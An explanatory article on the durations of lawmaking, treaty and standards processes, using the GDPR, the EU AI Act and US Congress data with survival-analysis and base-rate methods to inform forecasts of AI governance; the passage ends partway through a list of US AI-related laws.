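# How long laws, treaties and technical standards take to arrive, and what this implies for forecasts of AI governance

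## What is being timed, and from when to when

The duration of a lawmaking process is the time between two dated events, usually the appearance of a formal text and the day that text starts to bind someone. Researchers and forecasters measure it for national laws, treaties and technical standards, which are published specifications that let products from different companies work together or meet a common level of safety. Each of these processes has several dates that a writer could defend as the beginning or the end, and the choice among them can change the measured duration by years.

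The time it takes to make rules matters to people who work on AI policy because the technology moves faster than the procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, contrasts AI systems that improve "significantly month-to-month" with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of its examples is the legal threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more compute when the model answers, so a rule that counts only training compute may miss systems its drafters meant to cover. But "years" could mean two or seven, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a law can arrive before a given AI capability does.

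### The stages

A law usually starts as an idea, which is hard to date. The first event with a firm date is the proposal, when someone submits the first formal written text to the body that must decide on it. Adoption is that body's final decision on the text. Entry into force is the date from which the law legally exists as binding. Application is the date from which people must obey a given duty, and it often comes later because legislators give companies and regulators time to prepare. A law with one date of entry into force can have half a dozen dates of application.

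In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, must then agree on the same text. Each takes a position at first reading, and if the positions differ, the text goes to a second reading. After adoption, the presidents of the two institutions sign the law, the EU publishes it in its Official Journal, and it enters into force on a date set in the text.

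Treaties have an extra step after adoption, in which each state consents to be bound. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text. At an international conference, adoption normally requires the support of two thirds of the states present and voting. The treaty then opens for signature, but signing often doesn't bind a state. Where a treaty calls for ratification, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any legislation it needs.

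A treaty with many parties commonly enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require consent from particular kinds of state, or add a waiting period after the last necessary consent. Even then the treaty binds only the states that have consented, so the date it takes effect for a given country may differ from the date it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999. Governments can settle routine matters by exchanging two signed letters, and they sometimes do so because it is quick or avoids legislative approval.

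Technical standards follow a similar path, with committees in place of parliaments. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on a new proposal. It needs a simple majority, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of those experts then writes drafts until it reaches consensus. The parent committee comments and votes on further drafts until it also reaches consensus. All ISO members then have three months to vote on the resulting draft, which passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the draft also passes a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds, ISO publishes it as a standard.

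Those three ballots add up to eight months. The drafting between them has no fixed length, and a text that fails a later ballot goes back to the committee, so most of the variation in how long standards take presumably comes from drafting. Other standards bodies work in much the same way. The AI Standards Hub, a guide to the field, also describes a process in which a draft that fails its vote returns for another round.

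A standard is adopted when its final draft is approved. It has no entry into force, because it binds nobody until a law or a contract requires it. In the EU, companies that follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the standard must first appear in the Official Journal. A harmonised standard therefore has at least one more date than an ordinary one, and this extra date is when it gains legal effect.

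### One law, several durations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. According to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD*, the official file on the law's passage, the Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012 and the Parliament completed its adoption with a final approval on 14 April 2016. It was signed on 27 April and published on 4 May. Under Article 99, it entered into force on 24 May 2016, the twentieth day after publication, and applied from 25 May 2018.

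| From | To | Days | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Adoption | 1,541 | 4.2 |
| Proposal | Entry into force | 1,581 | 4.3 |
| Adoption | Application | 771 | 2.1 |
| Entry into force | Application | 731 | 2.0 |
| Proposal | Application | 2,312 | 6.3 |

The GDPR therefore took about four years from proposal to adoption, and more than six from proposal to the first day companies had to comply. A third of the longer period came after politicians had finished deciding. A company planning its compliance budget needs the longer figure, while someone forecasting whether a vote will happen before an election needs the shorter one.

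Adoption took 1,541 days. The Parliament took 777 days to reach its first-reading position, on 12 March 2014. The Council, which had been discussing the text since 2012, reached its own first-reading position 758 days after the Parliament. The Parliament accepted the Council's version within a week.

Some disagreements between sources about these dates are too small to affect a forecast. Digital Policy Alert, a policy database, gives the date of adoption as 27 April 2016, which is the date of signature. The European Commission's guidance document *Stronger protection, new opportunities* gives 6 April as the date the EU agreed to the reform. The two dates are three weeks apart in a process that took four years.

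The same database also labels the GDPR "in force" from 25 May 2018, the date it began to apply, and this error does matter. Anyone who collected durations using that label would record 2,312 days from proposal to entry into force instead of the correct 1,581, making the process look 46% longer than it was. The error would be hard to spot in a dataset where other laws carry their true dates of entry into force.

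### When the clock starts

The start point is harder to choose than the end point because there is less agreement about what counts. The GDPR, for example, replaced a directive that was about twenty years old. Counting from the start of that directive gives two decades for Europe to update its privacy law. That figure shows how long old rules can last, but it doesn't help predict how long a new proposal will take.

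The EU's AI Act shows the problem over a shorter period. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, models the gap between the spread of a technology and the spread of the rules that cover it. To set the model's main delay, the "legislation lag", Kim counts the 610 days (1.67 years) from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024.

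But the Commission had proposed the AI Act long before ChatGPT existed. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* dates the proposal to 21 April 2021, which is 1,198 days before the same end point and almost twice Kim's count. (EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* has 22 April, another harmless difference.) The count could start even earlier, at the summit on 1 and 2 October 2020 where EU heads of government asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems. That gives about 1,400 days. The proposal was already 588 days old when Kim's count starts, and the Council agreed its negotiating position six days later.

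Kim's number is a valid measure of how long the public lived with a new kind of product before a law on AI was in force. There is also some case for a late start. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, so April 2021 is too early a starting date for those rules.

Kim treats the 610 days as a delay that policymakers can shorten by starting legislative discussions sooner, but in the case that supplies the model's numbers, discussions had started well before the 610 days began. The period mostly covers the second half of a negotiation, so a faster negotiation would have shortened it as surely as an earlier proposal. Kim finds that starting a year earlier cuts the "social burden", the accumulated gap between technology and rules, by 64.2%, while halving the two-year rollout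 cuts it by only 30.3%. Kim warns that these percentages illustrate structural trends and are not precise predictions, and the warning applies especially to the 610-day input.

Suppose the Commission proposes a new AI law on 1 January 2027, and a forecaster wants to know when it might enter into force if it moves as the AI Act did. The AI Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force, which gives April 2030. The 610-day figure is also based on correct dates, but it starts from a product launch, so adding it to the proposal date gives September 2028, which is nineteen months too early.

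### Base rates, reference classes and two ways of forecasting

The reason for collecting durations carefully is to turn them into a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in McKinsey Quarterly. If you know only what city a woman lives in, your best guess at her height is the average for women there, which is the base rate. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you adjust upward to account for this information about her particular case.

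The outside view is a forecast based on past cases, and the inside view is one based on the particulars of the case at hand. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique, basing predictions on their plans and scenarios and neglecting past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside outside view*, someone who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days, which is the inside view. But they have finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so the outside view gives a forecast of thirty days.

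The formal version is reference class forecasting, which planners developed for large construction projects and the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. A forecaster picks a reference class, works out the distribution of its outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes two corrections that result. The best guess moves toward the class average, and the range around it widens toward the spread of the class. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) stresses that the method does not try to predict the specific events that will delay a project. For a law, the forecaster would not try to predict which government will object or which committee chair will stall.

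Kahneman describes a project on which a colleague's forecast, based on similar teams, turned out to be spectacularly accurate, but he says the accuracy was surely a fluke and proves nothing. The case for the outside view is instead that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to be realistic when both are applied with equal skill. It concedes that choosing the class is "both art and science" and that a method built on precedent can miss an outcome that has none. Both weaknesses matter for AI, where people disagree about whether the right precedents are privacy laws or arms treaties, or whether any exist.

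The inside and outside views combine best when past cases are timed from the stage the new case has already reached. The European Parliament settled its first-reading position on the GDPR on 12 March 2014, 777 days into the process. On the inside view, one of the two institutions was done and the rest might go faster, but the regulation took another 804 days to enter into force. The useful outside comparison at that point was how long earlier EU regulations had taken from the Parliament's first reading onward, since the first 777 days had already passed.

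The GDPR took 1,581 days from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took 1,198. Two laws are a small reference class for the next EU technology law, and both were enacted. An average of finished laws leaves out proposals that died or are still pending, because they have no end date.

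## Turning past durations into a probability

A proposal that has waited four years without success is still evidence about how fast proposals succeed. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that uses such evidence. Engineers use it when some light bulbs outlast the test, and medical researchers use it when some patients outlive the study. The event being timed in medicine is often a death, but here it is a proposal's success, so a proposal that "survives" is one that has not yet succeeded.

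### Survival curves and hazard rates

The survival curve, S(t), is the share of proposals still pending after time t. It starts at 100% and can only fall. If proposals stop being pending only by succeeding, the share that has succeeded by time t is F(t) = 1 − S(t).

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a proposal succeeds at time t, given that it has not yet succeeded. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, compares it to a speedometer reading, which describes one instant and may change in the next. The calculation includes only units that have not yet failed, which here means proposals that have not yet succeeded.

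Adding up the hazard from time 0 to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the survival curve is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), so either the hazard or the survival curve can be calculated from the other. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains this relationship for cancer researchers. The hazard is more useful for a proposal that is already under way. If the proposal has been pending for s years, its chance of success in the next u years is 1 − exp(−[H(s+u) − H(s)]), which depends only on the hazard between years s and s+u.

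In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same handbook, lists the formulas that follow:

- share still pending after time t: S(t) = exp(−λt)
- chance of success within time t: 1 − exp(−λt)
- median wait: ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ
- mean wait: 1/λ

If the hazard is constant, a bill that has been pending for six years has the same prospects as one introduced today. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to the rate at which AI agents fail on long tasks, and compares it to radioactive decay. An isotope's half-life is both the median lifetime of a new atom and the median remaining lifetime of an old one. Proposals often don't behave this way, but the model is a good starting point because it needs only one number.

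### Ten proposals

Suppose a researcher follows ten proposals for four years each. Three succeed, after one, two and three years. The other seven are still pending when the researcher stops looking. (The numbers are invented.)

The three successes took two years on average, which is the figure a list of enacted laws would give. Using all ten cases means counting the time each proposal spent waiting. The three successes waited 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years and the seven pending proposals waited 7 × 4 = 28 years, for a total of 34 proposal-years. With three successes in that time, λ = 3/34, or about 0.088 a year.

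| | λ per year | Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes only | 3/6 = 0.5 | 1.4 years | 63% | 86% |
| All ten proposals | 3/34 = 0.088 | 7.9 years | 16% | 30% |

Three of the ten proposals succeeded within four years, which gives the 30% in the bottom row. A forecaster using the top row would have expected nearly nine to do so.

Dividing the number of successes by the total waiting time gives the rate λ that makes the data most probable. A proposal that succeeds at time t contributes a factor of λ·exp(−λt) to the probability of the data, and one still pending after time c contributes exp(−λc), the chance of waiting at least that long. Multiplying the ten factors gives λ³·exp(−34λ), which is highest at λ = 3/34. *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, derives the general formula, which divides the number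 of observed events by the total time at risk.

The 7.9-year median deserves some suspicion because it is about twice as long as any proposal was observed. It assumes that the hazard stays the same in years five to eight, which the data don't cover. It also rests on only three successes, so the uncertainty is wide. The textbook's approximation for a study that stops on a fixed date gives a 95% interval for λ of about 0.025 to 0.235 a year. That puts the median wait between 3 and 28 years, and the two-year chance between 5% and 38%. Even this interval is too narrow if the ten proposals are linked, since the calculation treats them as independent. Seven bills waiting on the same committee chair provide much less information than seven unrelated ones.

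### Censored cases

The seven pending proposals are censored cases, meaning observation stopped before the event, so the researcher knows only that each wait exceeds four years. The textbook considers three ways to handle them. Dropping them is invalid because it removes the cases that have lasted longest. Waiting until they all finish is valid but impractical. The third is to count each one as a wait of at least the time observed so far, as the ten-proposal example does.

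Schulz and Koenig (2000) criticised an earlier study of EU decision-making for using ordinary regression, which can't include Commission proposals that the Council hadn't yet decided. Leaving out those proposals biased the estimates.

These methods work only if the censoring is uninformative, meaning that cases that drop out of view are as likely to succeed later as those that remain. Censoring at a fixed closing date usually meets this condition. A dataset built from news coverage probably doesn't, because journalists stop writing about a proposal when it stalls. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials, when patients leave because they are getting worse, and warn that the standard methods are invalid for such data.

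The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve from censored data without assuming any shape for the hazard. At each success, it multiplies the current estimate by the share of cases still being watched that did not succeed at that point. To show what this adds, we can change the example so that four of the seven pending proposals started late and were only 18 months old when observation ended, while the other three were watched for the full four years, as before.

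- At year 1, ten proposals are pending and one succeeds, so the curve falls to 90%.
- At year 2, five are still under observation and one succeeds. The curve falls to 4/5 of 90%, which is 72%.
- At year 3, four are under observation and one succeeds. The curve falls to 3/4 of 72%, which is 54%.

The estimated chance of success within three years is therefore 46%, even though only three of the ten have succeeded. The estimate can reasonably exceed 30% because four of the ten were not observed in years two and three.

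### Competing risks and the completion share

Now suppose that those four proposals are older, and that their sponsors withdrew them at 18 months. Withdrawal is a competing risk, an event that ends a proposal without success. If the researcher marks the four as censored, the answer is again 46%, but this is now wrong because the four can no longer succeed. Of the ten proposals, three succeeded within three years, four were withdrawn, and three are still pending after four years, so the share that succeeded within three years is 30%.

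*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) sets out the correction in two steps. The first step is to calculate the share of proposals still pending, counting both success and withdrawal as endings. In this example, the share is 90% after year 1 and falls to 50% when four of the nine remaining proposals are withdrawn. The second step is to multiply the chance of success at each date by the share pending just before it, and add up the results. That gives 1/10 × 100% at year 1, 1/5 × 50% at year 2 and 1/4 × 40% at year 3. Each product is 10%, so the probability of success by year 3 is 30%.

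The error is always upward. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which deals with COVID-19 deaths, warns that Kaplan–Meier overestimates the chance of the event when there are competing risks, and that the two methods agree when there are none. For proposals, the inflated number is roughly the chance of success if nobody ever withdrew one, a scenario that hardly any forecasting question is about.

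The same data also give a constant-hazard version. The proposals waited 6 + (4 × 1.5) + (3 × 4) = 24 proposal-years in all. The success hazard is λ = 3/24 = 0.125 a year and the withdrawal hazard is μ = 4/24 = 0.167. The chance of success by time t is then

F(t) = λ/(λ+μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ+μ)t)].

Over ten years this comes to 41%. A forecaster who used the success hazard alone would say 71%.

This formula has two parts. The fraction λ/(λ+μ) is the completion share, the fraction of proposals that ever succeed, and here it is 3/7 or 43%. The part in square brackets is the timing among the successes. The same split holds for any pattern of hazards:

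F(t) = completion share × G(t),

where G(t) is the share of eventual successes that have arrived by time t. If one proposal in ten ever succeeds, and 80% of those that do take less than two years, the chance that a new proposal succeeds within two years is 8%. Averages of enacted laws describe G(t) only. Reading them as F(t) amounts to assuming a completion share of 100%.

How long successful proposals take also depends on how quickly the others are abandoned. With the hazards above, successes take 1/(λ+μ), or 3.4 years, on average. If sponsors gave up three times as often, μ would be 0.5, the average would drop to 1.6 years, and the share of proposals completed would drop from 43% to 20%. The average would drop because more of the slow proposals would be abandoned before they could finish. So a legislature that passes its laws quickly may just be one that drops its slow bills.

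Measuring the completion share is harder than measuring the timing, because it requires knowing how every case ends. In the example, three of the ten cases succeeded and three are still pending, so the share lies between 30% and 60%. The share is easy to measure in legislatures where all pending bills die on a fixed date. It is much harder to measure for treaties, since an unratified treaty can wait indefinitely. For example, observers could not tell from the long wait of the 1986 companion to the Vienna Convention whether that treaty would eventually succeed.

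Medical statisticians face this problem with diseases that some patients never relapse from, and they call the patients who will never have the event the "cured" fraction. In the model that *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* describes, each case either belongs to the group that will have the event at some finite time or has an infinite wait. For proposals that nobody ever formally withdraws, the survival curve would then be

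S(t) = (1 − completion share) + completion share × [1 − G(t)],

which levels off above zero. The trouble is that a different story gives exactly the same curve. *survextrap*, which introduces a software package for extending survival curves, points out that the curve could equally come from a single group whose hazard falls towards zero, and that data cannot separate the two. *No cure for cure models* adds that any estimate of the cured fraction rests on the far end of the curve, where few cases remain and the estimates are at their least reliable. A completion share for a class of treaties is therefore partly an assumption about how long to wait before giving up on them.

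### Updating on a proposal's age

Forecasters are usually asked about proposals that have been around for a while. The chance that such a proposal succeeds in the next u years, given that it is still pending after s years, is

completion share × [G(s+u) − G(s)] / S(s).

In a hypothetical example, 30% of proposals eventually succeed and the rest stay pending indefinitely. Half of the successes arrive within two years, 90% within four and all within six. A new proposal then has a 15% chance of succeeding in its first two years. One that has already waited two years has a 12/85, or 14%, chance in the next two. After four years without success, the chance over the next two is 3/73, or about 4%.

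The result depends heavily on how long failed proposals stay pending. If sponsors had withdrawn half of the doomed proposals by year two, only 50% of the original group would still be pending instead of 85%, and a two-year-old proposal would have a 12/50, or 24%, chance. Survival is therefore a good sign where weak proposals are dropped early, but almost no evidence where they are left pending.

### When the hazard changes

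Some processes do not have a constant hazard. The hazard can rise before a deadline, such as an election or the end of a legislative term, because the deadline forces a decision. It can also fall with age as attention moves elsewhere. If a bill dies when the term ends, its hazard is zero from then on.

The easiest way to fix the constant-hazard model is to use a different constant for each period, which NIST notes can approximate any hazard curve. Suppose a bill in a 24-month term has a hazard of 0.2% a month for the first 18 months and 1% a month for the last six. The cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.002 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.096, so its chance of passing during the term is 9.2%. Spreading the same total evenly would overstate its chance in the first year (4.7% instead of 2.4%) and understate its chance in the last six months if it is still pending (2.4% instead of 5.8%). The constant-hazard model would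 also give the bill a chance of passing after month 24, when it has already expired.

Ord points out that mixing cases with different constant rates produces a group whose overall rate declines. Suppose half of all proposals have a hazard of 0.5 a year and half have 0.05, so the overall hazard starts at 0.275. After four years most of the fast half has succeeded, so the remaining proposals are mostly slow ones and the overall hazard is down to 0.114, although no individual proposal's hazard has changed. A falling hazard in the records therefore doesn't show that delay itself harms a proposal. For an old proposal whose type is unknown, the lower number is still the right one to use.

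A smooth formula can replace the separate pieces. The Weibull model adds one parameter, κ, to the constant-hazard model, and its hazard is h(t) = κλ(λt)^(κ−1). The hazard rises with age when κ is above 1, falls when κ is below 1, and is constant when κ equals 1. NIST's example is a fuel pump with κ = 1.5 and a scale (1/λ) of 8,000 hours, driven 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail in the first five years, and 48% of the survivors fail in the next five, whereas a constant hazard would give 30% again. A lognormal model allows a hazard that rises and then falls, which seems plausible for legislation because almost nothing passes in the first weeks and very old proposals rarely revive.

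Each extra parameter needs data to estimate it, so there is little point in fitting a Weibull curve with only three successes. The Kaplan–Meier curve is a good check on whether a constant hazard is badly off. In the original ten-proposal example, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives 80% after two years and 70% after four. The constant-hazard curve gives 84% and 70%, which is close enough for ten cases.

Cox regression accounts for the features of each case, such as the number of parties or the type of law. The model is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard of any shape, the x's are the features, and each β measures how much a feature raises or lowers the hazard. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, fitted it to 88 signed trade agreements. A feature that doubles the hazard does not quite double the probability. In the ten-proposal example, it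 would raise the two-year chance from 16% to 30%.

The regression does not estimate the baseline directly, and without a baseline we can say that one kind of proposal is faster than another but cannot calculate a probability. Like everything else here, the results also depend on how we choose start dates and treat pending cases. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, reviewed four studies of EU lawmaking speed. All four used survival analysis, which is the appropriate technique, but Golub found methodological problems in each that were serious enough to make its conclusions unreliable.

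### Events that have never happened

The formula for λ fails when there have been no successes, because it gives a rate of zero and so implies that every unprecedented law or treaty is impossible.

The classic fix is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S+1)/(T+2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years earlier, which gave 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen. By the rule, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215. Laplace chose both the start date and the unit of one day. He also said that the odds of a sunrise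 would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what makes the sun rise.

The choice of unit is a problem when the data are a stretch of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. From this same evidence, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but at 11/21, or 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials.

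Their solution is to keep cutting the time into finer pieces. If there are N pieces, the rule puts the chance of a second quiet decade at (N+1)/(2N+1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. For T years without the event and a forecast covering the next t years, the limit is

chance of no event = 1/(1 + t/T), so chance of the event = t/(T+t).

The unit of time cancels out. If T years have passed without the event, it has an even chance of happening within another T years, however long T is.

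The start date does not cancel out, and it affects the probability far more than the choice of time unit does. For a treaty on a technology that has existed for 70 years but that governments have discussed seriously for only three, the count could start from either point.

| Years without the event (T) | Chance in 2 years | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40% | 63% | 77% |
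| 10 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 70 | 2.8% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

The two-year chance is 40% if the clock starts with the discussions and under 3% if it starts with the technology. Both are correct uses of the formula. The results differ so much because the record supplies only one number, T, which depends on the start date the forecaster picked. Nearly all useful disagreement about a forecast from this rule is therefore about the start date.

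The count should leave out years in which the event could not have happened, because they carry no information about how likely it is now. A 70-year count is therefore too long if no government had any reason to want the treaty for the first 60 years. But a count that starts with the latest burst of interest may be too short, because such bursts may have come and gone before. Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much. Equal weight on the 3-year and 70-year counts gives a probability of about 21%, and 20 of those points come from the 3-year count.

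Sevilla and Erdil concede that the rule gives too high a probability when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula includes one imaginary success, which largely determines the result when there is little real evidence. They also advise against using the rule when the record (T) is much shorter than the forecast period (t), which rules out most ten-year forecasts from a three-year record. Where related cases exist, they recommend building them into the starting assumptions.

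Their defence of the rule is still decent. It never gives a probability of zero, and it gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or decades. They also derive it a second way, from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. The rule is quick to apply and gives a forecaster little room to steer the result towards a preferred conclusion. The imaginary success matters less as real ones accumulate. With S successes over a fixed period of T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). For the ten proposals, with three successes in 34 proposal-years, this gives a 20% chance of success within two years, against 16% from the simple rate.

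The estimate also falls on its own as time passes without a treaty. The three-year clock gives a 40% chance today of a treaty within two years. If five more years go by without one, T is 8 and the two-year chance is 20%.

As t grows, t/(T+t) approaches 100%, so the formula assumes that the event will eventually happen. In the terms used above, it sets the completion share to one. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 60% chance that governments will ever conclude the treaty should start the clock with that 60% and lower it as years pass without a treaty. With a three-year clock starting now, the formula's 40% becomes 24% (60% of 40%).

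## Bills in the United States Congress and in the states

The United States Congress sits in numbered two-year terms, each of which is also called a Congress. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Bills still pending when a Congress ends die, so every bill succeeds or fails within about two years of its introduction.

### The path of a federal bill

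The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages of a bill. Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce one, and the date of introduction is the proposal date for a federal law. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, so most bills stop at this stage without a vote.

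The majority party's leaders choose which of the remaining bills reach the House floor. Most of those go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate is slower because ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, three-fifths of the Senate, and can take several days. Senate leaders therefore often ask for unanimous consent to a quicker schedule, which any senator can refuse.

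Both chambers must then pass the same text, either by trading amendments or by appointing a committee from both chambers to write a compromise. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The last steps for a federal bill are usually short. The average time from final passage of a compromise text to its delivery to the President did not exceed 11 days in any year from 1989 to 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* (2022), though some bills took longer, including one from the 1990s that waited 176 days. In a more typical recent case, the House accepted the Senate's version of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026 and the President signed it two days later, according to Incumbent's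 vote tracker, *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress*. Nearly all of the uncertainty in forecasting a federal bill is therefore gone once both chambers have agreed on a text.

### How many bills become law

Members of the 116th Congress introduced 16,601 measures, and about 2% became law. LegiScan's bill database, *US Congress Legislature*, has comparable counts for other years.

| Congress | Years | Introduced | Completed | Share |
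| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111th | 2009–2010 | 10,964 | 311 | 2.8% |
| 114th | 2015–2016 | 12,073 | 326 | 2.7% |
| 116th | 2019–2020 | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
| 117th | 2021–2022 | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th | 2023–2024 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th, to early November 2026 | 2025–2026 | 19,835 | 140 | 0.7% |

The share halved between the 111th and 118th Congresses, mostly because members introduced 76% more measures. The number Congress completed fell by only 12%. A serious bill's odds may therefore have changed much less than the share did, since members can introduce bills they don't expect to pass. The totals also include resolutions that cannot become law, such as those that express one chamber's opinion, so the true share for bills is somewhat higher.

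The 0.7% for the current Congress can't yet be compared with the other shares, because that Congress hasn't finished. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws by mid-October 2026, the second-lowest total at that point in forty years. The lowest was the 118th Congress, with 106. But the 118th finished with 274 laws, according to the official list in the National Archives' *118th Congress*, so 168 of them, or 61%, arrived in roughly the last twelve weeks. The pace rose from about one law a week to about fourteen, while the number of pending bills grew by a much smaller factor.

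The hazard rate rises much more sharply before this deadline than in the invented 24-month example earlier, where it rose fivefold. A forecaster who sees a bill still pending in October of an even-numbered year should not conclude that it's dead. The deadline is also slightly flexible, because the President can sign a bill after Congress has adjourned. The President signed the 118th Congress's last law on 6 January 2025, three days after that Congress ended.

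Counting by bill number misses bills that become law as part of another bill. Leaders often fold the text of one bill into a larger one that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Research from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, covering 30 years of laws, found that more bills now become law this way than on their own. If so, the share of bills whose ideas become law is at least double the figure in the table. That may help explain why *State legislatures versus Congress*, by the bill-tracking software company Quorum, puts the share that Congress enacted over the past decade at 5.5%.

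Even 5% is a poor base rate for most bills that anyone would ask about. The rate includes thousands of bills that nobody expected to advance, and the ones that became law include some that rename federal buildings. As with the GDPR, it is better to compare a bill with others that reached the same stage. The comparison below uses figures from Volden and Wiseman (2024), *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, which traced bills through the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023.

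| Point reached | 115th | 116th | 117th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced in either chamber (LegiScan, own number only) | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Senate bill past the committee stage (own number or inside another law) | 31% | 31% | 47% |
| House bill passed by the House (own number or inside another law) | 35% | 36% | 40% |
| Senate bill passed by the Senate (own number only) | 55% | 46% | 64% |

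A bill's chances of becoming law rise most when it gets past its first committee. About 550 Senate bills per Congress got that far, and between a third and a half of them became law in some form. Passing a chamber raises the chances further, especially if that chamber is the Senate. About half of the bills passed by the Senate became law on their own, compared with 28% of those passed by the House in each of the three Congresses. More than half of the House-passed bills died in the Senate without a hearing. This fits the procedures, since House-passed bills still have to clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

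It also matters whether one party controls both chambers and the presidency. The Senate-passed bills did worst in the 116th Congress, when Democrats held the House and Republicans held the Senate and the White House. Three Congresses are too few to tell how much of that difference is due to divided control.

### Days from introduction to signature

Scholars have counted Congress's laws far more often than they have timed them. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, are an exception. They studied important bills from 1949 to 2010, defined as the quarter of bills with the most coverage in a standard yearly record of Congress. They fitted a Cox regression to the time from each bill's introduction to its final passage, or to the end of the Congress if the bill failed.

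*How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (2015), a summary for general readers, covers more than 2,200 bills and estimates that divided government adds about 60 days to the time a bill takes to be enacted. The effect appears only when the parties are moderately or highly polarised, as they have been throughout the period relevant here. Sixty days is 8% of a Congress, which is a real delay, but for most bills the bigger risk is probably that the extra time pushes them past the end of the term.

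Hughes and Carlson's example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which took 187 days from the introduction of its bill to the President's signature. It is an odd example because the bill began as a tax measure for members of the armed forces buying homes, and the Senate later replaced its text with health reform. The House had introduced its own health bill two months earlier, and the count from that bill is 252 days. Even that is short for such a contested law, and they point out that the debate began long before any bill.

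For AI specifically, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked at 684 federal documents that deal with AI, both proposed and enacted. They note that several of the enacted ones took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and give three cases:

- 664 days for a section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting law, which lists AI as a possible research topic
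- 445 days for a law setting up AI training for federal purchasing staff
- 435 days for a section of a law against human trafficking

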